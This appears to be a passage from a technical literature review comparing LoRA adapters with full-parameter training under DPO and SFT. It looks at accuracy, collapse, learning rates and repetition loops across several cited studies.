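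Full-parameter training reached 89.87% accuracy after SFT and 90.05% after DPO, compared with 87.70% and 88.48% for LoRA. Its lead was 2.2 points after SFT, and DPO narrowed it to 1.6 points.

The learning rates probably favoured full-parameter training. Feng and Yang apparently used $5\times10^{-6}$ for both LoRA and full-parameter DPO, which by the rule of ten is too low for the adapter or too high for the full model. In a separate SFT comparison of several ranks, the LoRA rate was only four times the full-parameter rate. Smaller weight changes alone could therefore explain LoRA's lower accuracy.

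The DPO loss that Feng and Yang print also differs from the standard one because it has no reference model. On a task with two labels, this makes it almost the same as SFT. If $d$ is the logit of the correct label minus that of the wrong one, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-d}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{printed}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta d}\right)$$

The only difference is the factor beta. If the code matches the formula, this explains why DPO without SFT reached 89.46%, almost as high as SFT alone. The experiment then provides little evidence about DPO, and it doesn't measure repetition, because the model only picks a label.

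Feng and Yang's second task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, could have shown repetition, but they scored the output by its overlap with Shakespeare's own lines and didn't count repeats. They conclude that full-parameter training also did better than LoRA on this task, but they report no comparison. Their settings list a rank-8 adapter. In one version, with 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts, DPO never improved on the SFT model and training became unstable.

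Oi and colleagues provide a comparison on a larger model, Llama-3-8B, trained on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Besides DPO and their own variant ADPO, they tested cDPO, which weights each token of a wrong answer according to how much it contributed to the error, and cADPO, which combines ADPO and cDPO. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on 500 harder problems from the MATH dataset.

| Loss | GSM8K, LoRA | GSM8K, full-parameter | MATH, LoRA | MATH, full-parameter |
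|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64.37% | 64.37% | 18.00% | 18.00% |
| ADPO | 68.08% | 67.32% | 21.00% | 20.00% |
| cDPO | 67.90% | 66.19% | 16.80% | 18.00% |
| cADPO | 68.76% | 68.39% | 20.20% | 19.80% |

The LoRA and full-parameter DPO results are identical to two decimal places on both GSM8K and MATH. That could be a coincidence, but someone may have copied the LoRA figures into the full-parameter table by mistake. The DPO comparison is therefore the least reliable, although it is the most relevant here. In the other three comparisons, LoRA scored 0.4 to 1.7 points higher on GSM8K, and the MATH results differed by two to six problems.

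The LoRA runs used rank 16 and learning rates of $2\times10^{-5}$ for DPO and ADPO and $4\times10^{-5}$ for the other two. The paper doesn't give the learning rate for the full-parameter runs. If they used the same rates, these were far above the usual range for full-parameter DPO, which could explain why those runs scored slightly lower.

Rank made little difference to ordinary DPO's accuracy on GSM8K, which was 63.53% at rank 4, 64.37% at rank 16 and 63.84% at rank 64. ADPO gained more from a higher rank, rising from 65.81% at rank 4 to 68.23% at rank 64. DPO did no better at rank 4 than at rank 64, so a low rank doesn't seem to have protected the model from damage that matters for mathematics. These scores are weak evidence about loops, however, because loops can be too rare to affect accuracy much.

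### Collapse and variety

The strongest support for LoRA as a safeguard during DPO comes from video generation. *Reg-DPO* (2025) found that full-parameter DPO often destabilised models, which then produced solid blue frames, grid patterns or constant flickering. LoRA prevented this collapse. The paper attributes the difference to the large weight updates in full-parameter training.

They also tried five adapter sizes, from rank 4 to rank 64, with alpha always set to twice the rank so that the scaling factor stayed at 2. The videos barely changed if the rank was too low, and the model could collapse as it did without an adapter if the rank was too high. Adam's steps don't shrink as the rank grows, so at a fixed scaling factor a higher rank tends to change the weights more. The collapse at high rank therefore fits the team's explanation.

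It also suggests that a lower learning rate might have protected the full-parameter runs. The team's main runs used LoRA at $5\times10^{-6}$. If the full-parameter runs used the same rate, it was ten times the rate *BA-DPO* used for full-parameter training of a small language model. The models in *Reg-DPO* also turn random noise into video instead of generating one token after another, so they lack the feedback that keeps a repetition loop going.

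*POET* (2025) reports no such collapse. It used DPO to train a language model that rewrites people's prompts for an image generator, and compared LoRA with full-parameter training under otherwise identical conditions. Full-parameter training gave no consistent improvement over LoRA. The rewritten prompts grew steadily longer over the rounds of DPO, which coincided with higher win rates. Some of the added length could have been repetition, but the paper doesn't report how much.

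A very low rank doesn't guarantee stable training either. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) ran DPO with a rank-1 adapter that contained 0.02% of the model's parameters. It set alpha to 32, which multiplied the adapter's effect by 32, consistent with the earlier point that a low rank doesn't limit the size of a change. To keep training stable, it averaged gradients over several batches and softened the preference labels.

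Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, used a more suitable design for comparing LoRA with full-parameter training. They trained TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, to produce toxic ones, as a test of steering a model towards text it rarely writes. They ran DPO, one of the baselines for their own method, with rank-8 adapters and with all the parameters, at learning rates of $10^{-5}$, $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$ and betas from 0.1 to 0.8. The range of learning rates is wide enough to allow for a tenfold difference between the best rate for LoRA and the best rate for full-parameter training.

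They also measured how similar the stories were to one another, but their discussion compares DPO with their own method and doesn't separate the LoRA runs from the full-parameter ones. Similarity between stories, like other measures of variety across outputs, would also miss most loops.

The idea that LoRA acts as a regulariser in preference training goes back to 2023, when Sun and colleagues reported PPO experiments without a KL penalty. Biderman and colleagues cite these experiments as a sign that LoRA might replace the penalty. In their own SFT experiments on code, they compared LoRA with conventional regularisation methods, including weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. These methods led to about as much forgetting as ordinary full-parameter training, while LoRA led to less.

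Weight decay is a weak baseline for judging LoRA as a regulariser because it pulls the weights towards zero, not towards their values before fine-tuning. The comparison may therefore overstate how effective LoRA is. A lower learning rate would be a better comparison, and Liu and colleagues found that full-parameter SFT with a lower learning rate can match or beat LoRA.

### When both methods move the model equally far

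Among these DPO comparisons, only *BA-DPO* gives the KL divergence for both methods. In its check on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, ordinary DPO ended with a KL of 0.038 with LoRA and 0.037 with full-parameter training. The LoRA learning rate was $5\times10^{-6}$, ten times the full-parameter rate. The two measures of bias were also similar for both methods, at 0.95 and 0.99 with LoRA and 0.96 and 0.99 with full-parameter training.

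LoRA and full-parameter training had nearly the same effect when they changed the model by the same amount. This is consistent with the idea that the outcome depends on the size of the change and that using an adapter makes little difference. But the check used a single random seed and measured bias, not repetition, which may behave differently.

In a third run, with LoRA at $2\times10^{-5}$, both bias measures rose to almost 1, yet the KL fell to 0.032. Two models with similar KL can therefore behave differently, which is a reason to compare loop rates at equal preference accuracy as well.

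*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* shows how much the choice of learning rate can change such a comparison. When the researchers repeated their test with the better learning rate for each method, LoRA's two-point deficit disappeared. LoRA scored 84.45% and full-parameter training scored 84.07%, which made them equivalent within a one-point margin.

The better learning rate also reduced the standard deviation of LoRA's score across 15 random seeds from 1.99 to 0.65 points. A poorly chosen rate can make a method look both worse and less stable than it is. This experiment used SFT on a classification task, but the same problem could affect any of the DPO comparisons above, most of which don't report tuning the learning rate separately for each method.

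### Where the adapter goes

In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured repetition with and without adapters in *hyperfitting*, an unusual kind of SFT in which developers train a model on a small dataset for so long that it almost memorises the data. Hyperfitting often makes greedy decoding less repetitive, although one would expect it to ruin the model. To find out why, they trained two small models on 2,000 texts for 260 epochs.

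They compared what was apparently full-parameter training with adapters in every layer and in only the last five. The table gives the share of repeated two-token sequences and how often each trained model's top-ranked token matched the original model's. Lower agreement means that training changed more of the model's choices.

| Training | TinyLlama-1.1B, repeated | TinyLlama-1.1B, agreement | Qwen2.5-1.5B, repeated | Qwen2.5-1.5B, agreement |
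|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 100% | 66.2% | 100% |
| Full-parameter | 14.0% | 57.0% | 65.2% | 54.5% |
| LoRA, all layers | 33.1% | 52.3% | 24.8% | 46.9% |
| LoRA, last five layers | 34.5% | 51.7% | 21.3% | 45.9% |

On TinyLlama, full-parameter training left less than half as much repetition as LoRA. But on Qwen, full-parameter training barely reduced repetition, while LoRA removed more than 60% of it. Which method reduces repetition more may therefore depend on the model, or on how well the settings suited each method.

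LoRA's advantage on Qwen can't come from changing the model less, because on both models the adapters changed the top-ranked token more often than full-parameter training did. In hyperfitting, though, changing the model removes repetition, whereas the argument about DPO is that too much change causes it.

Li and colleagues put adapters in the last five layers because hyperfitting changed TinyLlama mostly at the end of the network. The distance between the original and trained models' hidden states rose from 22.0 in the second-to-last layer to 81.6 in the last. Adapting only the last five layers cut the number of trainable parameters by about 80% and gave almost the same repetition on TinyLlama. On Qwen it appeared to do slightly better, but the difference is small compared with the measurement uncertainty.

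The choice of layers had a clearer effect on coherence. In 200 comparisons of text from the two Qwen adapters, an AI judge found the version with adapters in the last five layers more coherent 57.3% of the time and the other version 41.2%. Leaving the earlier layers untouched may have preserved more of the model's ability to write connected text. This somewhat supports the argument for restraint, but the restraint came from the choice of layers, not from a low rank.

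The hyperfitted TinyLlama was also much more certain of its next token than the original, yet it repeated itself far less. The average entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.86, compared with 2.08 for the original. Training had sharpened the distribution but had also changed which tokens ranked highest, often replacing those that would have continued a loop. A sharper distribution therefore doesn't always cause more repetition, which weakens the case that DPO causes loops merely by sharpening the distribution. Similarly, an adapter that kept the distribution flatter during DPO would not necessarily reduce looping.
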